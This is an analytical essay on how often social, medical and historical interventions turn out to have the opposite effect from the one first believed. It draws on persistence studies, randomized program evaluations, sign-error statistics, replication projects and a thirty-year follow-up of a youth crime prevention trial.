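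Another reply is that examples like this one are weaker evidence than they seem. The medieval longtermists are imaginary, so there is no prediction to compare with a result. The example also doesn't establish how the violence affected the far future. The immediate harm to its victims is clear, but some economists and psychologists have argued that the medieval Church weakened extended families by banning marriage between cousins, and that this made people more willing to trust strangers. If they are right, spreading Christianity also had long-run effects that many people today would welcome. And if most effects of this kind fade, even a large medieval mistake may make little difference now. That would not make the original verdict right, but whether the total effect was good or bad would depend more on the near-term harm, which is easier to judge.

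A stronger historical example might be gunpowder, which Chinese alchemists probably discovered in the ninth century while looking for an elixir of life. They would presumably have counted deaths from gunfire as harm, so the verdict doesn't depend on changing standards. But without them, somebody else might have found the recipe a few decades later. In that case, the alchemists' experiments only brought forward the harm, and whatever good came of explosives, by an unknown number of years.

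### The dispute over effects that last for centuries

Economists have tried to measure such effects with persistence studies, which test whether regions that differed in some respect centuries ago still differ in income, trust or attitudes today. Well-known examples link the slave trade to poverty in modern Africa, and medieval massacres of Jews to later support for the Nazis. If such results are reliable, researchers can estimate some historical counterfactuals, for example by using the places that escaped the slave trade to judge roughly how the others might have developed.

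Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argued that many of the results may be statistical accidents. The results typically have very large t-statistics. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its typical random error, and researchers usually treat a value above 2 as significant. The usual calculation assumes that each place provides separate evidence, but neighboring places resemble each other. If we draw income as height on a map, it forms broad hills and valleys. An unrelated variable, such as medieval heresy trials, does the same, and its hills will often line up with the hills or valleys of income by chance.

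Kelly tested this by generating pairs of unrelated landscapes and comparing them at 200 random sites on a square. When the resemblance between sites faded over about a third of the square's width, nearly half of the pairs had a t-statistic above 2, compared with about 5 percent for independent sites. He then examined 27 persistence studies from four leading economics journals and found that only about a quarter of the results held up against this kind of noise. In *Understanding Persistence*, a later paper on 25 studies, he found that adding simple controls for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

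Defenders of the literature replied that Kelly had tested the simplest version of each analysis, before the original researchers added controls meant to deal with this problem. For example, in a study linking Protestantism to education in nineteenth-century Prussia, random noise did better than Protestantism 56 percent of the time in the simplest version, but only 1 percent of the time with the full controls. They also argued that standard corrections for geographical clustering are good enough, and that Kelly's test exaggerates the problem.

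Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, addressed the first of these points by starting from versions with the full set of controls. Using a new method to remove geographical trends, they found that 2 of 30 studies had effects significant at the 5 percent level, and 2 more at the 10 percent level. They wrote that the legacies of history might be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

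Conley and Kelly also split the places in each study into a few large regional clusters and estimated the effect in each. In two thirds of the studies, at least one cluster's estimate had the opposite sign to the overall one. This is weak evidence of sign errors, because sampling noise alone would often produce such disagreements. If there were no effect at all and each study had four equally informative clusters, about 88 percent of studies would show at least one. If every cluster had the same true effect, as large as its own standard error, about half would. Two thirds lies between these figures, so the disagreements could come from a small effect with the same sign everywhere or from an effect that differs between regions.

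The second possibility would matter for any single verdict on a historical event. *LATE for History* (2021) treats both the effect of a historical cause and how much it persists as varying from place to place, so a persistence study estimates an average or some other summary of many effects. A positive average can include places where the effect was harmful. Comparing places also can't detect an effect that all of them share. If gunpowder made every region of Europe more violent to the same degree, a comparison between the regions would not show the increase.

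*Persistence* (Sevilla 2021) gives a more favorable assessment. It reviews seven of these papers, including the study of the Church and marriage, to help the philosopher William MacAskill decide whether to rely on them in a book. Sevilla found moderate evidence that some effects last for many generations. A simple average of the causal estimates suggested that a difference of one standard deviation (SD) in the historical event changes the modern outcome by about 0.11 SD, which in a simple regression would account for about 1 percent of the variation between places. Sevilla left open whether such effects usually fade, stay constant or grow. Journals seldom publish a finding that nothing persisted, so the published record may overstate persistence for the same reason that lists of failures overstate backfires.

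The average suggests that the typical long-run effect is modest, which fits the reply that the medieval example is weaker than it looks. But the sign of a modest effect is hard to establish with data this noisy. Many of the old interventions that people would most like to count are best recorded as "unresolved", as are disputed verdicts on early AI safety work.

### Bounding the rate

A researcher can still set limits on the rate by counting none of the unresolved cases as reversals, and then counting all of them. Suppose she lists 100 interventions before looking at how they turned out, and finds that 20 verdicts reversed, 45 held and 35 remain unresolved. The rate then lies between 20 and 55 percent, as long as the 65 settled verdicts are right. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for survey data with missing answers.

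Writing q for the share of unresolved cases that are really reversals, the rate is 0.20 + 0.35q.

| Share of unresolved cases that are reversals (q) | Rate for all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 31% (the same as among settled cases) | 31% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 55% |

To give a single number, the researcher has to defend a value of q. Dropping the unresolved cases amounts to setting q at 31 percent. One could argue for a value closer to 50 percent, because verdicts tend to stay unresolved when the good and bad effects are nearly equal, and the sign is then almost a coin flip. But some cases are unresolved only because the records are poor, which is little evidence about the sign.

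The gap between the bounds equals the unresolved share, here 35 percentage points, so collecting more cases in the same proportions will not narrow it. She can narrow it only by settling cases or finding evidence about q. Mistakes in the settled verdicts shift both bounds. If 10 percent of the reversed verdicts and 10 percent of the ones that held are wrong, the settled cases actually include 18 + 4.5 = 22.5 reversals, and the range becomes 22.5 to 57.5 percent.

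The range also depends on the choice of standard. Suppose that 8 of the 20 reversals came only from changed values. A researcher testing predictions of consequences would count those 8 as verdicts that held, and the range would fall to between 12 and 47 percent.

The unresolved share will usually grow with the horizon. If 80 of the 100 cases were unresolved and 6 had reversed after two centuries, the reversal rate could be anywhere from 6 to 86 percent. The researcher could get a much narrower range by including only interventions with a written prediction and a good comparison group, but then most of her cases would be recent social programs that evaluators followed for a few years.

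## The distribution of effects in evaluations of large social programs

Evaluators seldom follow recent social programs for long, but governments have paid for hundreds of randomized trials of them. That is enough to study the whole range of effects, including the many too small for a single trial to detect. Skeptics of good intentions often quote the usual summary of these trials, that most programs do nothing. This is evidence of harm only if some programs made things worse even though the average effect is near zero.

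### Rossi's metallic laws

The best-known summary of evaluations of large social programs comes from the sociologist Peter Rossi's *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987). The iron law states that the expected net impact of a large social program, meaning its effect relative to the counterfactual, is zero. A footnote limits the law mainly to programs that an established agency runs across a region or the whole country, excluding small demonstrations and programs run by their designers.

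Rossi's stainless steel law holds that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find a net impact of zero. He attributed this to selection. People who sign up for a program may have been about to improve anyway, or administrators may choose clients who are already recovering, and a weak evaluation credits the program with that improvement. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets in, so the apparent benefit shrinks. If Rossi was right about the direction of this bias, weak evaluations can also hide harm by making a slightly negative effect look positive.

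Peter Rossi's evidence for his "iron law" was two decades of American evaluations. Job retraining had not been shown to raise earnings, most attempts to rehabilitate prisoners had not reduced reoffending, and most educational innovations had not improved learning much over ordinary teaching. But he called the iron in his law "somewhat spongy" because old-age pensions and Medicare had dramatically improved the lives of older Americans, and a review of psychotherapy had found an average benefit of a third of a standard deviation. About harm, he wrote only that "even a few evaluations" had shown effects in the wrong direction, and he didn't count them.

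Sixteen years later, in *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) told a conference that the paper had caused him considerable embarrassment because it was easily misunderstood and often misused. He thought it still had readers largely because Daniel Patrick Moynihan had kept citing it to federal officials while he was in the Senate. The laws appeared to rest on data, but Rossi had done no empirical research on the question. He had read many evaluations and come away with a strong impression that most programs were ineffective. He no longer took the iron and stainless steel laws seriously as he had first stated them. Many well-conducted evaluations had found real effects, although he believed that the majority still found marginal effects or none. He also believed that small, poorly funded evaluators did most evaluations, with designs too weak to show whether a program was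 any good, so the worth of many programs remained unknown.

*Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance* (Besharov, 2024) describes Rossi's laws as an informal and humorous overstatement. Randall Brown judged in *The Evolving Art of Program Evaluation* (2020), a lecture that accompanied an award in Rossi's name, that the essence of the iron law still holds because evaluators find relatively few public programs effective. (One sentence in the lecture's abstract has the successes far outnumbering the failures, apparently by mistake.) Both are the impressions of experienced people, and estimating the share of programs that do harm requires the results of the trials themselves.

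### What later trials found

Straight Talk on Evidence, a website whose writers worked at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, reviewed the 13 large randomized trials that the US government had commissioned to evaluate entire programs authorized by Congress. In 11 of them, the program had no significant positive effect on the main outcomes, or a small one that disappeared soon after people left the program. The clear success was a National Guard residential program for high school dropouts, which raised earnings by 20 percent in the last year of the study. An adult job training program had a modest and less certain effect on earnings. In another report, the website said that close to 90 percent of the 90 programs tested by a federal education institute had "weak or no positive effects", as did about 75 percent of those tested for the Department of Labor.

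The phrase "weak or no positive effects" covers programs that helped a little, did nothing, or did harm, so a researcher needs the effect estimates to tell them apart.

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) analyzed 141 randomized trials of education programs, covering 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation in the United Kingdom and a federal evaluation center in the United States commissioned the trials. Both require evaluators to commit to an analysis plan in advance and to publish whatever they find, which removes much of the bias in the ordinary literature. The funders had considered every program promising, so the expected sign was positive in all 141 trials, and any program that truly lowered scores counts as a sign error.

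The average effect was 0.06 SD, or 0.04 when more precise trials were given more weight, and the median was 0.03. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* explains that an effect of 0.06 SD means a randomly chosen pupil from the treated group has a 51.7 percent chance of outscoring one from the comparison group. Estimates ranged from −0.16 to +0.74 SD. About 65 percent were positive, and 23 percent were significantly positive. Four trials, or 3 percent, found significant harm.

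Programs described as having "no positive effect" can still differ in their estimated effects. Two of the 11 disappointments are in this data set. The Teacher Incentive Fund, which paid bonuses to teachers in poor schools, has small positive estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 SD. A federal mentoring program has six estimates, all negative, between −0.01 and −0.05 SD. None of the six is significant, and they come from the same pupils, so they are not independent evidence. Still, the best guess is that the first program helped slightly and the second did slight harm. The first trial of private school vouchers in Washington, D.C., was also among the 11. A later trial has estimates of −0.09 SD in reading and −0.12 SD in mathematics, and the mathematics estimate is more than twice its standard error (its typical random error).

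Matthew Kraft's *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (2020) covers a much larger set of 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomized trials, and it isn't limited to trials whose funders publish all their results. One in four of the effects was zero or negative. The share varies a good deal with the kind of trial, as the table shows. Kraft's other shares are approximate because they are interpolated from his published percentiles.

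| Trials | Median effect (SD) | Estimates at or below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Kraft, all | 0.10 | 25% |
| Kraft, 100 pupils or fewer | 0.24 | 18% |
| Kraft, more than 2,000 pupils | 0.03 | 30% |
| Kraft, US Department of Education | 0.03 | 42% |
| Lortie-Forgues and Inglis | 0.03 | 35% |

Small trials should produce more negative results than large ones, because chance scatters their estimates more widely. A trial of 100 pupils has a standard error of about 0.2 SD. If the programs in such trials had a true effect of 0.03 SD (the median for large trials), about 44 percent of the estimates would be negative, compared with the 18 percent in the table. Kraft thinks the gap arises partly from publication bias and partly because researchers tend to test expensive, intensive programs on small groups. Both explanations are plausible, and his data don't separate them. The Department of Education's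 trials, whose researchers must register their designs and report their findings, have the highest share of negative estimates.

Kraft's later analysis, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023), found that 36 percent of effects fell below 0.05 SD. It covered 3,426 effects from 973 studies and had the same median of 0.10, according to edCentral's *What matters when considering effect size benchmarks*. Kraft wrote that publication bias surely hides many more failures. Most of the added evidence therefore has the same weakness, and a larger sample doesn't correct it.

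### From an average to a share of harmful programs

The iron law is consistent with every program having an effect close to zero, but also with half of programs helping substantially and half doing substantial harm. The expected value is zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how widely the true effects spread around the average.

If true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.05 SD and a spread (the standard deviation of effects across programs) of 0.10, then 31 percent of programs do harm, because zero is half a spread below the average. If the average is zero, 50 percent do harm whatever the spread, but a larger spread means greater harm.

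| Spread of true effects | Average 0: negative | Average 0: worse than −0.10 | Average 0.05: negative | Average 0.05: worse than −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 16% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 31% | 40% | 23% |

In the top row, when the average effect is zero, half of the programs are harmful, but hardly any do enough harm for a parent or teacher to notice. Anyone who quotes 50 percent as the backfire rate should also give the size of the harm.

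The share of negative estimates in a set of trials is not the share of negative true effects, because each estimate includes a chance error of its own. The two kinds of variation add up as squares. If the true effects have a spread of 0.10 and every trial has a standard error of 0.10, the estimates have a spread of 0.14. With an average of 0.05, about 36 percent of the estimates are then negative, against 31 percent of the true effects. With a standard error of 0.20 the figure is 41 percent. Chance pushes more results from above zero to below it than the other way, simply because more of them start above. (If the average were negative, counting estimates would understate the harm, and if it were zero, the two shares would be equal.)

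Lortie-Forgues and Inglis report enough to attempt the correction for their 141 trials. They attribute 68 percent of the variation between results to real differences and the rest to sampling error. Combined with the trials' standard errors, that implies a spread of true effects of roughly 0.05 SD. If the average is 0.04 SD and the effects follow a bell curve, about 21 percent of the programs lowered scores, although 35 percent of the estimates were at or below zero. Only about 4 percent lowered scores by more than 0.05 SD, the threshold below which Kraft calls effects small. By his figures, pupils around fifth grade gain about 0.40 SD or less in a school year, so a loss of 0.05 SD is more than a month of learning in a nine-month year.

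The 21 percent depends heavily on the assumption that effects follow a bell curve, though, which the data don't establish. If 39 percent of the programs raised scores by about 0.10 SD and the other 61 percent did nothing, the average would still be 0.04 and the spread 0.05, but no program would do harm. If those 61 percent were very slightly harmful instead, the average and spread would barely change, but most programs would have negative effects. This average and spread alone are compatible with any share of harmful programs from zero to about 61 percent.

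The number of significant harms does not show which distribution of effects is correct either. If no program had any effect, chance alone would make about 3.5 of the 141 trials look significantly harmful. The bell curve predicts about 4, and the version in which 61 percent of programs have no effect predicts about 2. Four trials found significant harm, a count too small to separate these possibilities. However, 32 trials found significant benefits, which is enough to reject the idea that every program did nothing. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis estimate that the average trial had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a benefit of 0.06 SD, and small harms are just as hard to detect.

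Their main test of whether a trial is informative compares two hypotheses, no effect and a benefit, with no hypothesis of harm. It uses a Bayes factor, which measures how much likelier the data are under one hypothesis than the other. On this test, 38 percent of the trials favored no effect, 23 percent favored a benefit, and the rest were uninformative. Harmful results count as support for no effect. For example, a trial of volunteering by secondary pupils found an effect of −0.09 in both English and mathematics, with a standard error of 0.04. The result is significantly negative, but by the usual guidelines for Bayes factors it is strong evidence that the program did nothing. The test is suitable for deciding whether to adopt a program, since a funder would reject both useless and harmful ones, but the 38 percent can include harmful programs.

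Brown recommends using Rossi's law as the starting point in a Bayesian analysis, which combines earlier beliefs with new data and gives the probability that the true effect exceeds any chosen value. This pulls implausibly large estimates toward the starting value. It also gives the probability that a single program did harm. A trial of Units of Sound, a reading program, estimated an effect of −0.08 with a standard error of 0.10. If we start from the bell curve with an average of 0.04 and a spread of 0.05, the probability that the program did harm is only about 36 percent. For the volunteering program, whose trial was more precise, it is about 90 percent.

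If the starting average is zero instead of 0.04, the probability of harm for Units of Sound rises to 64 percent. The difference between Rossi's zero and a real average of 0.04 hardly matters to someone looking for programs that transform children's lives, but it matters a good deal for whether programs help or harm. Most of their effects are so close to zero that a small shift in the average changes the sign of many of them.

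### Objections to judging programs by these trials

One objection is that the programs evaluators test are not representative. Under Rossi's zinc law, only programs likely to fail get evaluated, because officials who are certain a program works see no reason to check. His example was Social Security, which nobody had rigorously evaluated because it plainly raised the incomes of retired people. If he was right, harm is rarer among all programs than among those tested. He conceded that nobody can verify the law, because the only way to be fairly sure an untested program works is to test it.

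Some evidence counts against the strong version of the objection, that evaluators test only second-rate programs. In Vital City's *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail*, Jeffrey Liebman, who runs a research group that helps governments improve their programs, points out that even the most admired programs often have little or no effect. He cites a program in Camden, New Jersey, that intensively managed the care of patients who use health services heavily, and the South Carolina expansion of a well-known program of home visits by nurses. We can't learn much from these results about whether effects are positive or negative, because a famous program with no detectable effect could still have a small one in either direction.

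A related complaint is that the tested programs are too weak to matter. In Houston, police officers telephoned crime victims to ask how they were and whether they needed help, but could offer little except referrals to other agencies. Rossi considered the treatment essentially zero, and the victims thought no better of the police than victims who had not been called. However, stronger programs would not necessarily have a lower rate of sign errors. If doubling the dose of every program doubled every effect, the average and the spread would both double, so the share of harmful programs would stay the same and each harm would be twice as large. A higher dose would reduce that share only if it raised the average by a larger proportion than the spread.

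Other defenders of social programs attribute failures to poor delivery. Rossi thought this a common cause, and his best example is payments to released prisoners. In a randomized experiment in Baltimore, three months of minimal support lowered re-arrests by 8 percent. When state employment agencies ran larger versions in Texas and Georgia, they paid people only while they were unemployed, as such agencies usually do. The payments then discouraged work, and longer unemployment led to more arrests than the planners expected. This harm was about as large as the payments' benefit, so the net effect was about zero. A somewhat stronger disincentive to work would have made the programs harmful overall.

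The objection is right that a program can fail even when the idea behind it is sound, but someone predicting the effect of a new program usually needs to know what will happen when an ordinary agency runs it. Brown, who wants evaluators to collect much more data on delivery, accepts that agencies would also vary in how they carried out an expanded program, and would probably follow the design less closely than in the trial. Liebman adds that several of the admired programs he discusses received plenty of attention to delivery. Kraft reports that, of 67 education programs the US Department of Education funded because of earlier success, only 12 had significant positive effects at larger scale.

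A more serious problem is that trials measure only some of a program's effects. One British trial paid pupils for effort, to improve their motivation, but judged the result by national examination scores. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis think a direct measure of motivation would have made an effect easier to detect. They are probably right, since Kraft reports that effects are often two to four times as large on tests designed to match a program as on broad state tests. But the larger effects may reflect narrow knowledge that pupils can't use elsewhere. Unmeasured outcomes may include benefits, but they may also include harms, as McCord found with programs that affected both health and crime.

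Programs that hand out money are a useful test because there is little doubt that they raise recipients' incomes. The American income maintenance experiments guaranteed poor households a minimum income. Researchers ran them to measure side effects that economists and officials were uncertain about, including how much less people would work and whether more couples would divorce. Whether the total effect is positive or negative depends on these side effects and on how much weight each one gets, so a trial that measured only income would have recorded a success without showing which it was.

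The main outcomes of one program can also differ in sign. A British small-group tutoring program for secondary pupils had estimated effects of −0.16 SD in English and +0.05 SD in mathematics. The funder's reviewers gave that trial the lowest possible quality score, so the gap may not be real. When a trial had several main outcomes, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis picked one at random, so this program could enter their data as either the most harmful of all or a modest success. Other rules for choosing gave similar overall results, but that does not make the sign recorded for any one program reliable.

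An average over places can also hide harm. Most of the federal programs in the review by Straight Talk on Evidence fund local organizations, which spend the money as they choose. Head Start, which provides preschool education for poor children, pays for centers that differ in their teachers, curriculum and hours. Its average effect had become insignificant by first grade, but according to the review, some centers probably worked while others were ineffective or even harmful. A list of 13 national programs could therefore contain no program that is harmful on average but many harmful centers, so a researcher has to choose whether to count programs or centers.

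Finally, the sign depends on what the comparison group receives. Evaluators of the Perry Preschool, a small early program in Michigan, compared its pupils with children who almost all stayed at home. In the later national Head Start trial, most children in the comparison group attended some other center, which Kraft gives as one reason its measured effects were smaller. As with the juvenile boot camps, a program can do worse than its comparison group and still be better than nothing. Liebman would add a group that receives the program's cost in cash, because a program is worth expanding only if nothing else is known to do more good for the same money. Many programs with a small positive effect might have a negative one when compared with cash.

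## How often repeated studies disagree about direction

When a program's true effect is close to zero, a second study can easily find an effect in the opposite direction from the first. This can happen by chance, since each study samples different people, or because the program works differently somewhere else. Researchers in medicine, development economics and psychology have measured how often this happens.

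### Sampling sign error

A sampling sign error, or Type S error, occurs when a study's estimate has the wrong sign because of who happened to be sampled. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the Type S error rate as the chance that a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign. The rate depends on the study's power, its chance of getting a significant result given the true effect.

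Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56 percent of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48 percent for everyone else. The 8-point difference had a standard error of 3.3 points and was statistically significant. But other research on sex ratios usually finds differences of about 1 point or less, so they asked what results the same survey would produce if the true difference were 1 point. An estimate would be significant only if it was above +6.5 or below −6.5 points. The chance of a significant positive estimate would be 4.9 percent and of a significant negative one 1.1 percent, so about 19 percent of significant results would have the wrong sign. Significant results would also overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

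The table applies the same calculation to other true effects.

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Wrong sign, all estimates | Wrong sign, significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the survey, if the true difference is 1 point) | 6% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 26% | 5% |
| 0.83 | 13% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

A study produces a significant result with the wrong sign only if chance cancels the true effect and then pushes the estimate past the significance threshold on the other side. This quickly becomes unlikely as the true effect grows, and Gelman and Carlin consider wrong signs a problem only when power falls below about 10 percent.

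The method's weakness is that it depends on an assumed true effect. If the true difference in the survey were 0.1 points, 46 percent of significant results would have the wrong sign, so a skeptic can make almost any finding look unreliable by assuming a small enough effect. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised that Gelman said he would not use the method in practice and thinks the calculations have mainly rhetorical value. The 2014 paper had recommended doing them both before and after collecting data.

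### Chance errors in medical trials

With enough trials, researchers can estimate the distribution of true effects instead of assuming one. van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used 23,551 randomized trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a collection of reviews of medical treatments. For each trial they divided the estimated effect on the main outcome by its standard error. This ratio equals the true effect divided by the standard error, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The variances of these two parts add, so subtracting 1 from the variance of the ratios removes the noise. For example, the ratios in one group of trials in their model have a standard deviation of 1.74, which falls to √(1.74² − 1) = 1.42 without the noise. This method gives the distribution of true effects across all the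 trials, but not the true effect in any single trial.

The median power was only 13 percent, and about 88 percent of trials had less than the 80 percent that planners usually aim for. Planners choose a sample large enough to detect a benefit that would matter to patients, but most treatments turn out to have smaller effects than that, so van Zwet and colleagues don't conclude that the planners miscalculated.

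Low power makes a trial's result hard to repeat, but it has much less effect on whether a significant result has the correct sign. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) used the same data to estimate the chance that a trial's estimate has the correct sign, given its P value. The P value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. The table uses the version the journal updated in January 2024, and its bottom row averages five narrower bands.

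| P value | Share of trials | Estimate has the correct sign | Identical trial would be significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 11% | over 99% | 86% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 4% | 99% | 58% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 3% | 98% | 48% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7% | 91% | 26% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33% | 79% | 15% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 30% | 59% | 8% |

The sign is correct in 98 percent of significant estimates and 71 percent of nonsignificant ones. Because 71 percent of trials were not significant, about 21 percent of all estimates have the wrong sign. Almost all of these errors are in the nonsignificant trials, which a careful reader would consider inconclusive.

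The published distribution also implies that two identical trials of the same treatment would point in opposite directions about 28 percent of the time, or about 7 percent if the first trial was significant. The treatment's true effect is the same in both trials, so a researcher who counted every change of sign as a reversal would record a reversal rate of 28 percent even if no verdict based on adequate evidence had ever changed.

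The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, in *Are 2% Sign-Errors in Clinical Trials a Statistical Crisis in Science?*, questions how much can be concluded from the 2 percent error rate for significant results. The model of van Zwet and colleagues has many small effects but none that are exactly zero. A model in which 57 percent of the trials test treatments with no effect fits the data equally well, and in that model 10 percent of significant results are false positives. In the worst case consistent with the data, 14 percent are. Schimmack says the data can't show which model is right.

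The choice of model matters much less for counting sign errors than for a doctor deciding whether a drug works. In Schimmack's alternative model, nearly all the false positives come from trials of treatments with no effect, so they don't count as sign errors. In this model, well below 2 percent of significant results have the opposite sign to a real effect.

The estimates have two other limits. van Zwet and colleagues didn't know whether a positive number in the database meant that patients did better or worse, so the 2 percent is the chance of getting the direction wrong and doesn't measure how many treatments harm patients. They also assumed that the trials were unbiased, but a flaw in a trial's design can produce a highly significant result with the wrong sign.

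### Similar programs in different places

The second study of a program is often run in another country by another organization. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, examined how much results vary between such studies in international development. According to Collins, in *Generalisability*, the data cover 635 papers and 20 types of intervention, such as cash transfers, bednets and microfinance. Vivalt reports that an inference from one study about the effect in a similar study has the correct sign 61 percent of the time, the median across pairs of an intervention and an outcome, such as bednets and malaria.

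Sources give different figures for this. Vivalt (2019), a set of slides with the same title, gives 67 percent. An earlier draft also gives a figure of 61 percent, but that is the chance that a positive and significant result would be followed by an insignificant one. The forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* quotes this figure along with the chances that the next result would be positive and significant again (32 percent) or significant and negative (7 percent).

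The published 61 percent is an estimate from a statistical model of how much true effects vary, not a count of pairs that agreed. On her website, Vivalt describes the aim as predicting the true effect of a similar program in another setting. If a program helps in 73 percent of places and does harm in the other 27 percent, the effects in two places chosen at random will have the same sign in 0.73² + 0.27² = 61 percent of cases. The published figure is therefore consistent with the effect having the less common sign in about a quarter of places. The true share may be smaller, because chance errors in the first study also lower the agreement, but according to the slides, sampling accounts for only 9 percent of the variation between results.

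The example also shows that 61 percent understates how well people can predict the sign. Someone who ignored the first study and always predicted that the program would help would be right 73 percent of the time. The usual sign across many places is a better predictor than a single earlier study, so a planner should use all the earlier studies together.

Programs differ widely around the median. According to the slides, the chance of getting the sign right was at least 90 percent for only a few combinations of program and outcome: bednets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and school enrollment, and text message reminders and attendance. For microfinance and financial literacy training, it was only slightly better than 50 percent for most outcomes. The appropriate rate for a new program therefore depends on which of these it resembles.

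Chance can explain only part of the 7 percent of cases in the earlier draft where a significant negative result followed a significant positive one. If a program had the same effect in both places, and that effect was zero or positive, the second study would be significantly negative at most 2.5 percent of the time. The rest must come from programs with negative true effects, real differences between places, or differences in how researchers ran the studies. *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication* argues that comparing signs shows whether an effect carries over to another setting only if the two studies have essentially the same design. Vivalt's evaluations often differ in design, so her figures may overstate how often moving a program changes the sign of its effect.

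According to a forum discussion of Vivalt's results, the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks results carry over to new settings much better than Vivalt thinks they do, and is not convinced by how Vivalt measures this. Vivalt replied there that researchers who understand why a program works should be able to predict its effects better, but she worries that small details of how an organization runs the program often matter more. In her data, even results from Kenya do not predict other results from Kenya very well. If she is right, a trial by one organization is weak evidence about the same program run by another, even in the same country.

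### Replication projects

Psychologists and economists have also repeated published experiments with new participants, keeping the procedure as close to the original as they could, which removes most of the differences in design. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies. Of the original results, 97 percent were statistically significant, compared with 36 percent of the repeats. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with about five times as many participants, and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13 (62 percent). In 2026 the SCORE project, a larger effort in the social and behavioral sciences, reported a significant effect in the original direction for about half of the 164 papers it retested.

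The remaining 38 percent of the experiments that Camerer and colleagues repeated are not necessarily reversals, because a repeat can fail their standard by finding a smaller effect in the same direction, no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. The eight failures averaged an effect of about zero. If their estimates were scattered evenly on either side of zero, about four would point in the opposite direction, or 19 percent of the 21 experiments. But most of these would be tiny effects with uncertain signs, and a researcher who required evidence of a real effect in the opposite direction might count none of them.

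A failed repeat is only weak evidence that the original effect was zero. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares predicted replication rates with actual results. In experimental economics, a result with a P value of exactly 0.05 has only about a 1 in 4 chance of being significant again. If the repeat fails, the probability that the true effect is close to zero rises only from 16 to 21 percent. The paper attributes most of the differences in predicted replication rates across its applications to differences in typical sample size. A field with small studies will therefore record many failures even if few of its original findings have the wrong sign.

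These experiments are also an imperfect guide to interventions, because many of them test a theory about behavior and aren't meant to help anyone. A reversed sign would show that the theory was wrong, but not necessarily that anyone was worse off. Failed replications are more relevant to how much estimates shrink when researchers repeat a study than to whether the sign changes.

### Errors that every repetition shares

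Replication can reveal errors that differ between studies, but not errors that all the studies share, such as stopping too early. The hypothetical program that did good for 5 years and then harm for 20 would look beneficial in every trial that ended in year 3. Those trials would agree on the direction of the effect, and larger samples would only make researchers more confident in it.

Suppose the short-run estimate has the wrong sign with probability e, and the long-run effect has the opposite sign to the short-run effect with probability f. If the two are independent, the estimate gives the wrong long-run sign with probability

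e(1 − f) + f(1 − e).

If e is 2 percent, as it is for significant results in the Cochrane trials, and f is 20 percent, the total is about 21 percent. Repeating the trial until e is zero would reduce the total only to 20 percent. The 20 percent is made up, and short trials can't measure f, however many are run. To estimate it, researchers have to find the people from the original trials years later and see how they are doing.

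## Long-term follow-ups of randomized trials

A few research teams have traced the participants in a randomized trial years or decades later, which preserves the original comparison and lets them check the early results. Some found harm where those results had been neutral or good, and others found benefits that nobody had seen at first.

### Programs that looked worse later

The physician Richard Clarke Cabot founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts in 1935 to keep boys from poor families out of crime. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial. Staff matched 650 boys aged 5 to 13 into pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counselor. For an average of five and a half years, counselors visited the boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their parents. The other boys received no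 special services. Wartime shortages forced the organizers to drop some pairs in 1942, leaving 253 pairs.

The first two follow-ups found no effect. By 1948, three years after the program ended, 96 treated boys and 92 controls from the original 325 pairs had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 treated boys and 95 controls from the remaining 253 pairs had been convicted of serious crimes, though the treated boys had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344).

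The third follow-up, McCord's *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978), reached a different conclusion from the first two. McCord traced the men in middle age and found that those who had received the program tended to speak well of it, but had done worse than the controls in criminal behavior, illness, early death, occupational status and job satisfaction.

Lost participants can't explain much of this, because by 1979 McCord's team had found records for all but 12 of the 506 men. The choice of outcomes is a bigger worry. The crime finding covers only men with at least one conviction, among whom the treated men were more likely to have two or more. Randomization makes the whole groups comparable, but not the offenders within them, since the program may have affected who offended. McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes. If a program has no effect on 40 outcomes, chance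 will produce about one significant harm and one significant benefit. Chance would not usually produce several harms and no offsetting benefits, but outcomes such as alcoholism, illness and poor work tend to occur together, so they are not independent evidence.

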